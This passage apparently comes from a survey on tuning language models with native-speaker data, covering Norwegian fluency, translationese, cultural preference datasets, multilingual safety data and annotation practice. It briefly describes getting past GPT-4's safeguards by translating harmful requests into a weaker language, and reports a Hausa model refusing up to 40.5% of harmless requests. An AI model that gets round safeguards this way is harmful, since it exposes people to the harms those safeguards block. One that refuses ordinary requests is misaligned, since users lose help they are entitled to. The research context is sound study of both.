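Samuel and colleagues compared this model with two others. For the first, they took the same checkpoint, already trained on the 1,000 English examples, and tuned it directly on Norwegian translations of the No Robots responses. They made the translations with Tower-Plus, which they considered the best open translation model that supported Norwegian. The second was Mistral's assistant version of Mistral Nemo, which had also served as the judge.

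The evaluation used 100 prompts by native Norwegian speakers, with one response from each model to each prompt. This gave 300 pairs of responses, and five native speakers rated all of them. The raters were instructed to ignore accuracy, completeness and creativity, and to decide only which response was more fluent or whether the two were equal. The model that more raters preferred won the pair, and a tie gave each model half a point.

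| Model | Average win rate | Against reinforcement learning | Against translated tuning | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.7% | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated tuning | 60.0% | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 10.3% | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

The 67.5% figure is the most useful because the two models it comes from had the same base, source data and number of training samples, while the averages also include each model's easy wins over Mistral Nemo. With 100 prompts, its margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

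About a third of the comparisons between the top two models were ties, which implies roughly 51 wins and 16 losses for reinforcement learning. Both models wrote good Norwegian, and Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese. For example, when asked to describe Eurovision, the translation-tuned model began one answer with "Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest…". The structure works in English ("First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is…") but is close to ungrammatical in Norwegian. A later version from the same training run answered naturally.

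Mistral Nemo may have done poorly for reasons beyond awkward phrasing. It answered the Eurovision prompt in Danish, since the two-word request is the same in Danish and Norwegian, and the guidelines counted a response in another language as less fluent. It also made plain grammatical mistakes in Norwegian. Even so, a model trained using Mistral Nemo beat it more than nine times out of ten.

### Changing the judge and the starting examples

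For further experiments, the team replaced the raters with an automatic fluency score. They built it by training NorMistral on pairs of better and worse Norwegian: learners' sentences with and without corrections, and original sentences alongside versions translated into English and back. When the human raters had a clear preference, the score agreed with it 85.5% of the time, while an individual rater agreed with the consensus 83.2% of the time.

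The three models scored 92.2%, 85.7% and 65.3%, the same order as in the native speakers' judgments. However, the scoring model has the same base model as two of the models it scores, and it was trained to give lower scores to machine-translated text, so it could exaggerate differences that a reader would hardly notice.

Samuel and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges:

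| Judge | Fluency of the judge | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0% | 92.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9% | 92.1% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 93.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.067, which is close to none. Eight judges are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but it is stronger evidence that the judges' scores differ by 45 points while the trained models' scores differ by about 2. All eight judges scored between 86% and 92% on a Norwegian reading test, so the result does not apply to a judge with poor Norwegian.

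Fluency started at 87.5%, because the model still gave some answers in English, then rose to about 93% and stayed there as reinforcement learning continued. With tuning on translations, fluency fell as the model learned to answer consistently in slightly unnatural Norwegian.

The starting examples provide the cleanest evidence about translation. The team gave the model the 1,000 LIMA examples either in English or in machine-translated Norwegian, then continued with the same reinforcement learning:

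| Starting examples | Final fluency |
|---|---|
| English, one pass | 94.2% |
| English, two passes | 93.2% |
| English, four passes | 92.8% |
| Translated into Norwegian, one pass | 91.0% |

The first and last rows differ only in the language of the examples. A thousand translated examples lowered the final score by about 3 points, and later training on the model's own responses did not reverse the drop. The effect is small, though, and the team does not report how much the score varies between repeated runs.

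### The missing native comparison

None of the models learned from responses by Norwegian writers. The main comparison was between a model that learned from its own sentences and one that learned from translated sentences, so it changed both who wrote the sentences and whether they were translated. Training on responses by people who write good Norwegian might have produced an equally or more fluent model. The model could also have learned things that its own responses lack, such as the conventions of a Norwegian job application.

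The experiment covered only Norwegian. Although Norwegian has only about 5 million speakers, it was a favourable choice because it is close to English and researchers had already pretrained several models on it. Samuel and colleagues say that their method preserves fluency but cannot suddenly create it. If a base model writes eight awkward responses, the judge can only choose among them. The native speakers rated only fluency, so the test does not show which model's answers they would have found more useful.

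The Basque arena seems to contradict these results. Participants gave similar language scores to models trained on English instructions and to those trained on a million machine-translated Basque ones. One possible reason is that the Basque models also trained on ordinary Basque documents, much as Kunz suggests for Swedish. Another is that arena participants voted on language alongside content, while the Norwegian raters had guidelines, training and a list of things to look for. Differences that careful readers notice may matter little in casual conversation but would matter more in a letter or an article.

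### Would better translation solve the problem?

Better translation reduces the damage, but the available tests don't show that it removes it. Samuel and colleagues translated No Robots with five different systems and tuned a model on each version:

| Translation system | Parameters | Fluency of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7% |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4% |
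| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5% |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4% |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2% |

The choice of translator changed the results by more than 17 points. The best version still scored 6.5 points below the reinforcement-learning model used in the human test.

Stronger general-purpose models also produce translationese. Kunz and colleagues collected 600 English subtitle lines that an OPUS system had translated awkwardly into Swedish. A native speaker wrote more idiomatic versions, and a second compared these with GPT-5's translations. GPT-5 did as well as the human in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. It translated "I had an old bone to pick with you" into Swedish that meant "I had an old horn in your side", misusing a Swedish idiom related to the English "thorn in the side". A Swede would speak of having an unplucked goose with someone. The team chose lines that OPUS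 had translated badly, so GPT-5 would fail less often on ordinary text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

How a developer asks for a translation also matters. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three expert translators mark unnatural passages in translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. They counted a document as having significant translationese if more than a fifth of it was marked. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones met that threshold.

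Asking for natural language did not reliably help, and in one comparison it raised GPT-4's rate from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish its own finished translation reduced the rate from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did on its first attempt. This may be relevant to the Swedish result, since Kunz asked Gemma for idiomatic wording in a single pass.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the examples that teach models to translate. The experts checked 500 of these from a widely used training set and found significant translationese in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. The team then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the data: the original, fresh translations by GPT-4, and the original translations after GPT-4 had polished them. The experts ranked the results from 1 (best) to 3:

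| Training data | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original translations, polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The comparison with fresh GPT-4 translations shows that the gain did not come simply from using a stronger model's text. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest perplexity also improved the naturalness and quality of the translations, but removing too many made both worse.

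These models were trained to translate, not to chat, and the source sentence may encourage literal wording. Kunz and colleagues found that smaller models chose the idiomatic Swedish version more often when the English sentence was not in the prompt, but still often chose the translationese. An assistant answering a Swedish question has no English sentence to copy, so it may produce less translationese than Li and colleagues measured.

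Filtering by perplexity could also go wrong in a smaller language, because it assumes that the model gives unnatural text a low probability. Li and colleagues found that this was broadly true, most clearly in Chinese, but Kunz's Swedish models often gave the translationese sentence the lower perplexity. For "hidden costs", the 8B model gave a lower perplexity to "gömda kostnader", which uses a verb for physically hiding an object, than to the correct "dolda kostnader". A filter based on that model could remove the better Swedish.

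### Translated text in pretraining

The Norwegian method depends on a base model that learned its language from natural text, and such text may be hard to find. Thompson and colleagues (2024), cited in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, report that large parts of the web are machine-translated, especially in lower-resource languages. A base model can therefore learn translationese before fine-tuning.

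*Dialects of Translationese* tested this in English, where good native tests exist. The experiment used small models (125 million parameters) trained on English text that Gemma had translated from 24 languages. None predicted native text as well as a model trained on the same amount of native English. With a gigabyte of training text, perplexity on news articles was 11.8 for the native model and at least 13.3 for the models trained on translations.

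Training on translated text also made the models' grammar worse, but only with the larger amount of data. With 100 megabytes, several models trained on translations did about as well as the one trained on native text. With a gigabyte, the native-text model scored roughly 75% on a test of English grammar, compared with 74.4% for text translated from Swedish and 69.0% for text translated from Javanese. Models did better when the source language's sentence structure was closer to that of English (a correlation of 0.61). Translating into English is usually easier than translating out of it, so the losses may be larger in a language that translation systems handle less well.

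However, models pretrained on translated text can do very well on benchmarks. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either this text or HPLT 2.0, a collection of web text in the target languages. Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the final benchmark score that the HPLT models reached after 100 billion. With equal amounts of training, they scored about 15% higher.

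These gains may have nothing to do with translation. The English source had passed a strict quality filter, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that better source text alone could explain all of them. They also found that many benchmark questions resembled the translated documents more closely than the native ones.

Benchmarks were also poor at detecting differences in fluency. In Swedish, models trained on text from three translation systems had nearly identical benchmark scores, even though human raters found clear differences between the systems. When a judge model, DeepSeek V3.1, compared how the models continued the beginning of a sentence, it ranked them in the same order as the translation systems. The judge rated all three models at least as fluent as a model trained on native text.

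Human readers compared the models' continuations without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the native-text models more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text models more often in Norwegian Bokmål. The results for individual languages are preliminary because there were only 482 judgements, including 243 in Swedish and 20 in Spanish. But in Swedish, Finnish and Spanish, the readers' preferences went against the judge model's scores, which showed no loss of fluency from translated text.

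Compared with models trained on translations, models trained on native Norwegian text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering a national broadcaster's quiz questions. The models trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science. Idahl and colleagues recommend using translated text alongside native text, since English sources can add general knowledge but contain few Norwegian idioms.

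## What do native speakers' preferences change about values, culture and safety?

Preferences from native speakers can make a model better at answering questions about their culture, and safety examples written in a language can make a model safer in that language. It is harder to tell whose values the model learns this way. People who share a language often disagree about which answer is best, and a survey of 15,000 people found wide disagreement within each of the five countries it covered.

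### What a translated comparison keeps

Translating a preference comparison changes the language of the two responses but keeps the judgement about which is better. Suppose an American annotator sees two English replies to a dinner invitation, a plain refusal and a vague promise to try to come, and prefers the refusal. Even if a translator puts both into faultless Japanese, the label still reflects an American's idea of good manners, and a model trained on it learns to be blunt in Japanese.

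An editor can remove foreign assumptions from translated instruction data by rewriting the response. Rewriting isn't enough for translated preference comparisons, because the wrong response may still be marked as better after both have been corrected. Someone who knows the culture has to choose between them again.

Translation can also weaken the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated 10,000 English safety comparisons into Hausa, which has more than 200 million speakers in West Africa. Google Translate softened the harmful language. If a rejected response loses its threat or insult in translation, the model learns to avoid harmless text. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the comparisons, restoring the harmful language in the rejected responses and checking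 that the preferred ones were still proper refusals.

### Forty yuan in a red envelope

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' judgements of answers to culture-specific questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. One Chinese question was whether it is bad to give 40 yuan in a red envelope, the traditional wrapping for a gift of money. Llama 3.1 8B replied that this was not necessarily bad, because the money had nothing to do with the envelope. The reply missed that 40 is an unlucky amount, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". After preference tuning on CARE, the model warned about this.

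The team mainly used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, π₀ is the probability from the starting model, and β is a constant, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the warning about the number four 150 times more probable and the reply about money 150 times less probable, the bracket is about 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Over a 50-token answer, a 150-fold increase requires each token to become only about 10% more probable.

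An annotator who had never heard of the superstition might have preferred the practical reply. The chosen and rejected responses would then swap, and the same calculation would make the model less likely to give the warning.

### How much CARE improved cultural answers

The team first looked for cultural questions in existing datasets and found fewer than expected. Only 457 of Aya's 14,210 Arabic pairs and 1,324 of its 4,909 Chinese pairs qualified. Few of these questions concerned social norms or everyday common sense, so native speakers who had lived abroad read online posts about culture shock and wrote roughly 650 new questions about things that surprise newcomers. The full set has 3,490 questions, including some about other cultures.

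Nine models answered each question. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators ranked the answers by how culturally appropriate they were and rated each from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a training pair. The team set aside 150 questions per language for testing, which left 1,513 in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese for training. GPT-4o then scored the tuned models' answers from 1 to 10 against human-written references. Its scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.93.

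| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, although Mistral's barely moved in Chinese and Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural knowledge at the start gain more from preference tuning. That fits Mistral but not Llama, whose Chinese score started almost as low and rose more than any other. Preference tuning couldn't make up for a weak base model. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 9.2 in Chinese, 8.0 in Arabic and 8.5 in Japanese without training on CARE.

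General ability hardly changed. After tuning in Chinese, Llama's score on a Chinese exam benchmark went from 55.5% to 55.2%, and its score on the English one stayed at 69.1%. The Arabic and Japanese versions scored about the same or slightly better on exams in their own languages.

Some of the improvement may have had little to do with local culture. In another experiment, the team tuned Llama separately on two equal-sized sets of Chinese-language comparisons, one about Chinese culture and one about foreign cultures. Its score on Chinese culture rose from 3.78 to 4.87 with the Chinese set and to 4.69 with the foreign set. The foreign set therefore produced more than four-fifths of the gain, perhaps by teaching the model what a good answer to this kind of question looks like. The Arabic results are better evidence that local content matters. Comparisons about Arab culture raised the score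 from 3.30 to 3.51, while those about foreign cultures lowered it to 2.98.

CARE also did better than translations of two synthetic English preference datasets, winning 19 of 20 comparisons across models and languages. But the English sets were general-purpose, so they differed from CARE in subject as well as in who judged the answers. A fairer test would be to have native speakers judge the translated pairs again and compare their labels with the original ones.

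The Japanese annotators could immediately answer 93% of the common-sense questions about their own culture and 87% of those on social norms, but only 17% of those about cultural entities, such as particular people, places and works. Web pages had roughly the opposite strengths. The best page among Google's top ten results scored an average of 2.7 out of 10 for Chinese social norms, compared with 6.5 for proverbs, slang and literature. Native judgement is probably most valuable for customs that locals take for granted and seldom write down.

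### Do multilingual preferences make better reward models?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected judgements on a much wider range of requests. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of these and Indonesian, the smallest, 2%. The prompts came from real users, and two different models answered each one. Three to five fluent speakers compared the answers and were told to mark down any in the wrong language.

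The team trained one reward model on the multilingual comparisons and another on the English ones. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the multilingual model scored 82.4% and the English model 79.9%. On JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the English model scored higher, with 73.7% against 69.4%.

The multilingual model's main strength was that its accuracy fell less when the wrong answer was longer than the right one. It dropped from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English model's dropped from 84.6% to 59.8%. A different company managed the multilingual annotators, and many of the prompts came from a different collection, so language may not be the reason.

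Both tests are in English, so these results do not show whether the multilingual model is a better judge of Korean or Polish. *mR3* (2025) offers some indirect evidence, reporting that reward models trained only on English data did best on an English test but underperformed on multilingual ones. However, one of those multilingual tests, M-RewardBench, is largely a translation of the English test into 23 languages, so it keeps the English test's choices of the better answer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces an alternative that covers common sense, values, safety and language use in 10 cultures.

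### How far people in one country disagree

Researchers need many people to judge the same answers before they can tell a country's preferences from those of individual annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this for Meta with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Professional translators put 60 everyday prompts and their answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. People in each country then chose the answers they preferred, so no preferences were carried over from another country.

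Participants chose among four answers to each prompt. In most sets, the answers varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For example, a person who tells a chatbot about a loss might want an answer that draws on faith or one that doesn't mention faith.

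In all five countries, preferences centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people favoured each of the four combinations of values, so a national average would be a poor guide to what an individual wants. The team wrote the answers to differ in values, and people would probably disagree less about answers to a request such as shortening an e-mail.

The 21 models in the study varied much less than the people did. Almost all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and this range matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. The language of a prompt can therefore affect the values in the answer, even though a person's values can't be identified from the language they use.

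Such uniform answers give annotators little to choose between, which limits what a model can learn from preference tuning. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking the model to write all four together and represent diverse values. They then tried to tune Llama models towards particular values, using a judge model to choose the preferred answers. The tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained on the diverse answers, but only about half the time when trained on the usual kind.

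Meta used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see where they disagreed.

Other datasets make agreement look higher than it is. Wang and colleagues removed comparisons on which their annotators differed sharply. Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, and their annotators agreed closely on the rest. These are reasonable ways to get consistent training data, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that treating all disagreement as error removes real differences in people's values.

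### One language, many countries

Speakers of a language may also live in very different societies. CARE's Arabic preferences come mainly from two people, but Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries. A Moroccan annotator might not have known one of the dataset's examples, a specifically Lebanese proverb about a person who does not smile even at hot bread.

Opinions do not always divide by language either. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that people in New Zealand and the Netherlands held views similar to each other's and to those in Australia, Brazil and Great Britain, but unlike those in most other countries. The main languages of these five countries are English, Dutch and Portuguese. The paper also found that models consistently matched opinion poorly in several countries, including Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Bangladesh and Myanmar.

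Some safety researchers now define harms by country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses 25 kinds of harm for each country, drawn from that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. Similarly, *TWGuard* (2026) argues that developers have often translated or adapted Chinese safety data from English and may miss differences between Chinese-speaking regions.

### Harms that depend on local knowledge

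A model must recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers labelled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, as with a request for help with suicide, and "local" if recognising it would take cultural or historical knowledge. One Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao should not be educated. The prejudice is clearer to a reader who knows that the Philippine education system has left out this indigenous group. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

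Native speakers supplied the original prompts but not the preferences. A model rewrote 100 of the prompts in each language to produce many more, two models answered them, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The team then tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in six languages, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. Before tuning, it gave harmful answers to about 36% of global prompts and 26% of local ones. These are the rates after instruction and preference tuning:

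| Safety prompts used in training | Harmful answers to global prompts | Harmful answers to local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training on either local or global harms reduced both. Local prompts worked best even against global harms, which surprised the team. Perhaps learning to recognize indirect prejudice makes a model less likely to produce harmful responses in general, but this is one experiment on one base model. With instruction tuning alone, the advantage of local prompts was smaller and less consistent.

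The benefit also varied by language. Harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic but only 32% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts became more common. Aakanksha and colleagues could not explain the French result. Overall, the tuned model's answers to general requests beat the original model's 71% of the time, so the added safety did not make the model less useful.

GPT-4 also decided which answers in the table were harmful, and it missed much of the harm that native speakers found. Native speakers who rated a sample judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4. After tuning, the figures were 30.5% for native speakers and 14.4% for GPT-4, so the rate fell by about half on either measure. The team suspected that GPT-4 was less reliable on culturally sensitive examples.

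### Safety examples written in Japanese

*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) relied more on human writers. Its dataset, made for the Japanese research consortium LLM-jp, has 1,800 sensitive questions with reference answers. The categories of harm came from an English dataset called Do-Not-Answer, but annotators wrote the Japanese questions and answers from scratch. Nobody told them to include local content, but 27% of the examples contained some. One is a request for well-paid *yami-baito* (shady part-time jobs that can draw people into crime), which a dataset translated from English would be unlikely to include.

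The team added part of this data to the instruction-tuning set of a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored the results on 336 separate questions, using the reference answers as a guide:

| Safety data added | Unsafe answers | Safe and useful answers | General helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| 1,464 examples | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| The same examples, repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

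The model became much safer without losing general helpfulness. The share of answers that were both safe and useful also rose, so the model was not simply refusing everything. The test questions came from the same project and covered the same categories as the training examples, which probably helped. No version was trained on translated safety data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain depended on writing the examples in Japanese.

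### What refusals hide in Hausa

In the Hausa experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B refused all 500 harmful prompts before any tuning, but a judge model rated 96% of the refusals as poor Hausa. Like the unadapted Llama model in Basque, Qwen seemed safe mainly because it could not handle the language.

Every tuned version also refused every harmful prompt. After instruction tuning on the 3,000 corrected examples, the model wrote its refusals in better Hausa but refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced these unnecessary refusals to 24.5% and improved the model's Hausa further. Preference tuning reduced them to 11%, but about 95% of the refusals of harmful prompts were again in poor Hausa. One likely reason is that preference tuning rewards the difference between two responses and does not directly reward fluent writing.

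Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that more data improved instruction tuning even when the data was noisy. But they did not train on equal amounts of corrected and uncorrected examples, so they could not measure the value of the corrections. All the ratings came from Google's Gemini, and no native speakers checked whether they reflected good Hausa.

Most languages have little native safety data for a better test. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* finds that three of five native collections for Hausa deal with hate or offensive speech, while French has a purpose-built set covering four of the six kinds of harm audited. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that almost no native-speaker datasets on scams, coercion or grooming exist outside a few languages.

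Some recent work has begun to provide material for testing models. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) has 2,951 prompts in Albanian. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs corrected literal translations with versions that native speakers rewrote to suit local usage. Researchers can use these pairs to check whether a model recognises a danger only when the wording resembles English.

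### Shared standards or local ones?

The case for shared standards begins with harms that almost nobody disputes. A person at risk of suicide needs the same protection in Hausa as in English. Weak safeguards in one language also endanger speakers of other languages, because an attacker can translate a request into the weaker language. Yong and colleagues (2023), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, got past GPT-4's safeguards this way.

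Shared standards can also protect minorities from prejudice in their own country. If most of a country's annotators look down on the Badjao, a model trained on their preferences may learn that prejudice. Representing the majority faithfully would then make the model worse for the people most vulnerable to it.

Supporters of local standards can reply that global standards also come from particular people, so they aren't necessarily universal. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and the 21 models in Meta's survey matched fewer than half of the preferences people expressed. Outsiders may also overlook harms that are obvious to locals, and laws differ between countries.

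Local choices about which harms to include also need scrutiny. Lemofouet and colleagues dropped four categories of harm from their Hausa data, including privacy violations and white-collar crime, because they considered these Western concerns or of little local importance. Some Hausa speakers might disagree, such as those who have lost savings to a dishonest company.

The Japanese team, Suzuki and colleagues, combined the two approaches. They took their principles from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement, and opposed discrimination and illegal activity while protecting human rights and democracy. Within those limits, their annotators supplied local knowledge and tried to present several views on sensitive subjects without taking sides. The team also plans to add questions whose appropriate answer or official position differs between countries.

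This division of labour seems sensible. Native speakers are the best judges of what a request means and how an answer will sound, and most Chinese speakers could explain what is wrong with 40 yuan. But a handful of annotators cannot speak for everyone who shares their language on whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving person with religion. A developer who has many people's judgements of the same answers can at least see when opinion is split, and train the model to ask what the user wants or offer more than one view.

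## What annotation does native-speaker fine-tuning require?

Native-speaker fine-tuning requires people who can write or judge well in the language, rules for what counts as good writing, and a way to check the work. Volunteers can produce a lot of data, as Aya's did, but they produce far more in some languages than in others. Paying annotators gives a developer more control. At advertised wages, 10,000 comparisons with three judges each would cost about $11,000 to $15,000 in Indonesian and $45,000 to $60,000 in Finnish, before the cost of managing the work.

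### Choosing a variety and a register

Before anyone writes an example, a project has to decide which form of the language its model should use. European and Brazilian Portuguese, for example, differ in grammar, spelling, vocabulary and formality. A dataset that mixes the two may produce a model that switches between them, much as the early Polish models were inconsistent in their use of capital letters.

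In many languages, a writer must also choose a level of formality. The Yoruba pronoun that roughly means "they" can also refer respectfully to one person. Singh and colleagues let Aya's contributors follow the norms of their own communities, and told anyone in doubt to imagine the "voice" they would expect from a language model. This respects local usage, but two people may imagine different voices. A developer of a single assistant would probably do better with a short style guide covering forms of address, spelling and gender. In French, a writer who doesn't know a teacher's gender has to write something like "un/e enseignant/e".

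These decisions leave some speakers out. Aya kept its languages separate, so it has few examples of people mixing languages in conversation. It includes several varieties of Arabic, such as Moroccan and Egyptian, but none of the regional Malay dialects spoken in some Malaysian states.

### What "native speaker" certifies

A native speaker learned the language in childhood and can usually tell at once whether a sentence sounds natural. But the person may not know medicine, write clearly, follow the standard spelling or speak the same dialect as the model's users. Someone who spoke one language at home and went to school in another may find it hard to write a formal letter in the home language.

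Native speakers who have moved abroad may also have lost touch with life in their home country. In an undated advertisement, *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*, Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, seeks people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who can read, write and evaluate Simplified Chinese. A person who left Chengdu 20 years ago could meet these requirements without knowing how people there now book a doctor's appointment.

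Projects set very different entry requirements:

| | Aya | HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | Norwegian fluency study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Volunteers, through open registration | The translation company Translated | Five master's students, hired by the researchers |
| Language requirement | Contributors chose the languages they knew | Fluency | Native speakers |
| Task | Write, edit and rate prompt–response pairs | Compare two responses overall | Compare two responses for fluency |
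| People per item | One writer, with optional editing and review | 3 to 5 judges | 5 judges |

A good entry test resembles the job, so a writer should submit a piece of writing, and a judge should rate examples whose answers the team has already agreed on. Samuel and colleagues gave their students detailed guidelines and ten practice examples, then held a seminar to discuss disagreements before the main work began.

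Annotators' subject knowledge needs to be tested separately from their fluency. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming, but listed fluency as the only requirement for the multilingual part. A Korean chemistry question could therefore go to someone who is fluent in Korean but knows little chemistry. The Thai project described earlier avoided this problem by having specialists review every example in their field.

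Even a good test can fail if someone other than the person who passed it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in annotation accounts, in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone in another country and the two split the pay. The developer may then not know who is judging the answers or where that person lives.

### Finding prompts that people need

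Aya's contributors wrote their own prompts, and the organisers encouraged them to draw on their language, culture, literature and history. One asked in Igbo how people celebrate the new yam festival. Another asked in Persian how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod has (about 4,000). The Telugu volunteers included as many Sathakams, a traditional kind of poetry that children learn at school, as they could find.

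A translated English dataset would have few prompts like these. But these prompts reflect what volunteers wanted to preserve, which may differ from what people ask an assistant to do. For example, a dataset can have many prompts about poems and festivals but none asking for help with a complaint to a landlord.

Wang and colleagues instead took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023 that ChatGPT users chose to share. The team suspects that these users kept their requests simple because models were then weak in languages other than English. Usage records can't show what people would have asked if they had expected a good answer. A project could find out by asking nurses, teachers and shopkeepers what they would like help with.

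Singh and colleagues note that, for many African languages, news is easier to find online than other kinds of writing. Prompts based on existing text in these languages will therefore tend to favour the grammar and vocabulary of news reports over those of everyday speech.

### Writing, editing and reviewing in Aya

Aya collected its data between May and December 2023 through a website that worked on phones and computers. About 46% of users used phones. At first, all users needed an account with Discord, a chat service that is hard to use or uncommon in some countries. When the team added Google accounts as an alternative, registrations jumped in several countries that had few or none before.

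Contributors could write a new prompt-response pair, edit an existing one, or review someone else's edit. The organisers loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the system, partly to show newcomers what a prompt and response should look like. The guidelines called for correct spelling, a clear instruction and an answer in full sentences. They also banned text from other language models in new pairs.

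The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs:

| How contributors produced the pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrote it from scratch | 138,844 |
| Edited a pair by an Aya contributor | 43,641 |
| Edited a template-generated pair | 11,013 |
| Edited a machine translation | 7,757 |
| Edited a pair from xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 |

Two-thirds of the edits were to pairs that Aya's contributors had written. The team released all the original pairs, plus any edited version that differed by at least five characters. The dataset therefore includes many exchanges in two versions, and has at most about 160,000 distinct exchanges.

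How much work editing saves depends heavily on the translation. For a separate test set, Aya paid professionals to correct machine-translated prompts in six languages, with a second person checking each correction. They changed about 85% of the prompts in both French and Russian. But they made fewer than 6 edits per 100 words in French, compared with 37 in Russian, where writing a new prompt might have been almost as quick. One English prompt was "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". In the Spanish translation, the options became "discouraged or tired", and the editor had to know that a bleak is a fish to correct them.

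Contributors also checked one another's work. Reviewers saw the original pair beside the edited version and rated the edit from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. They could see the editor's name, which may have led them to rate edits by people they knew more generously.

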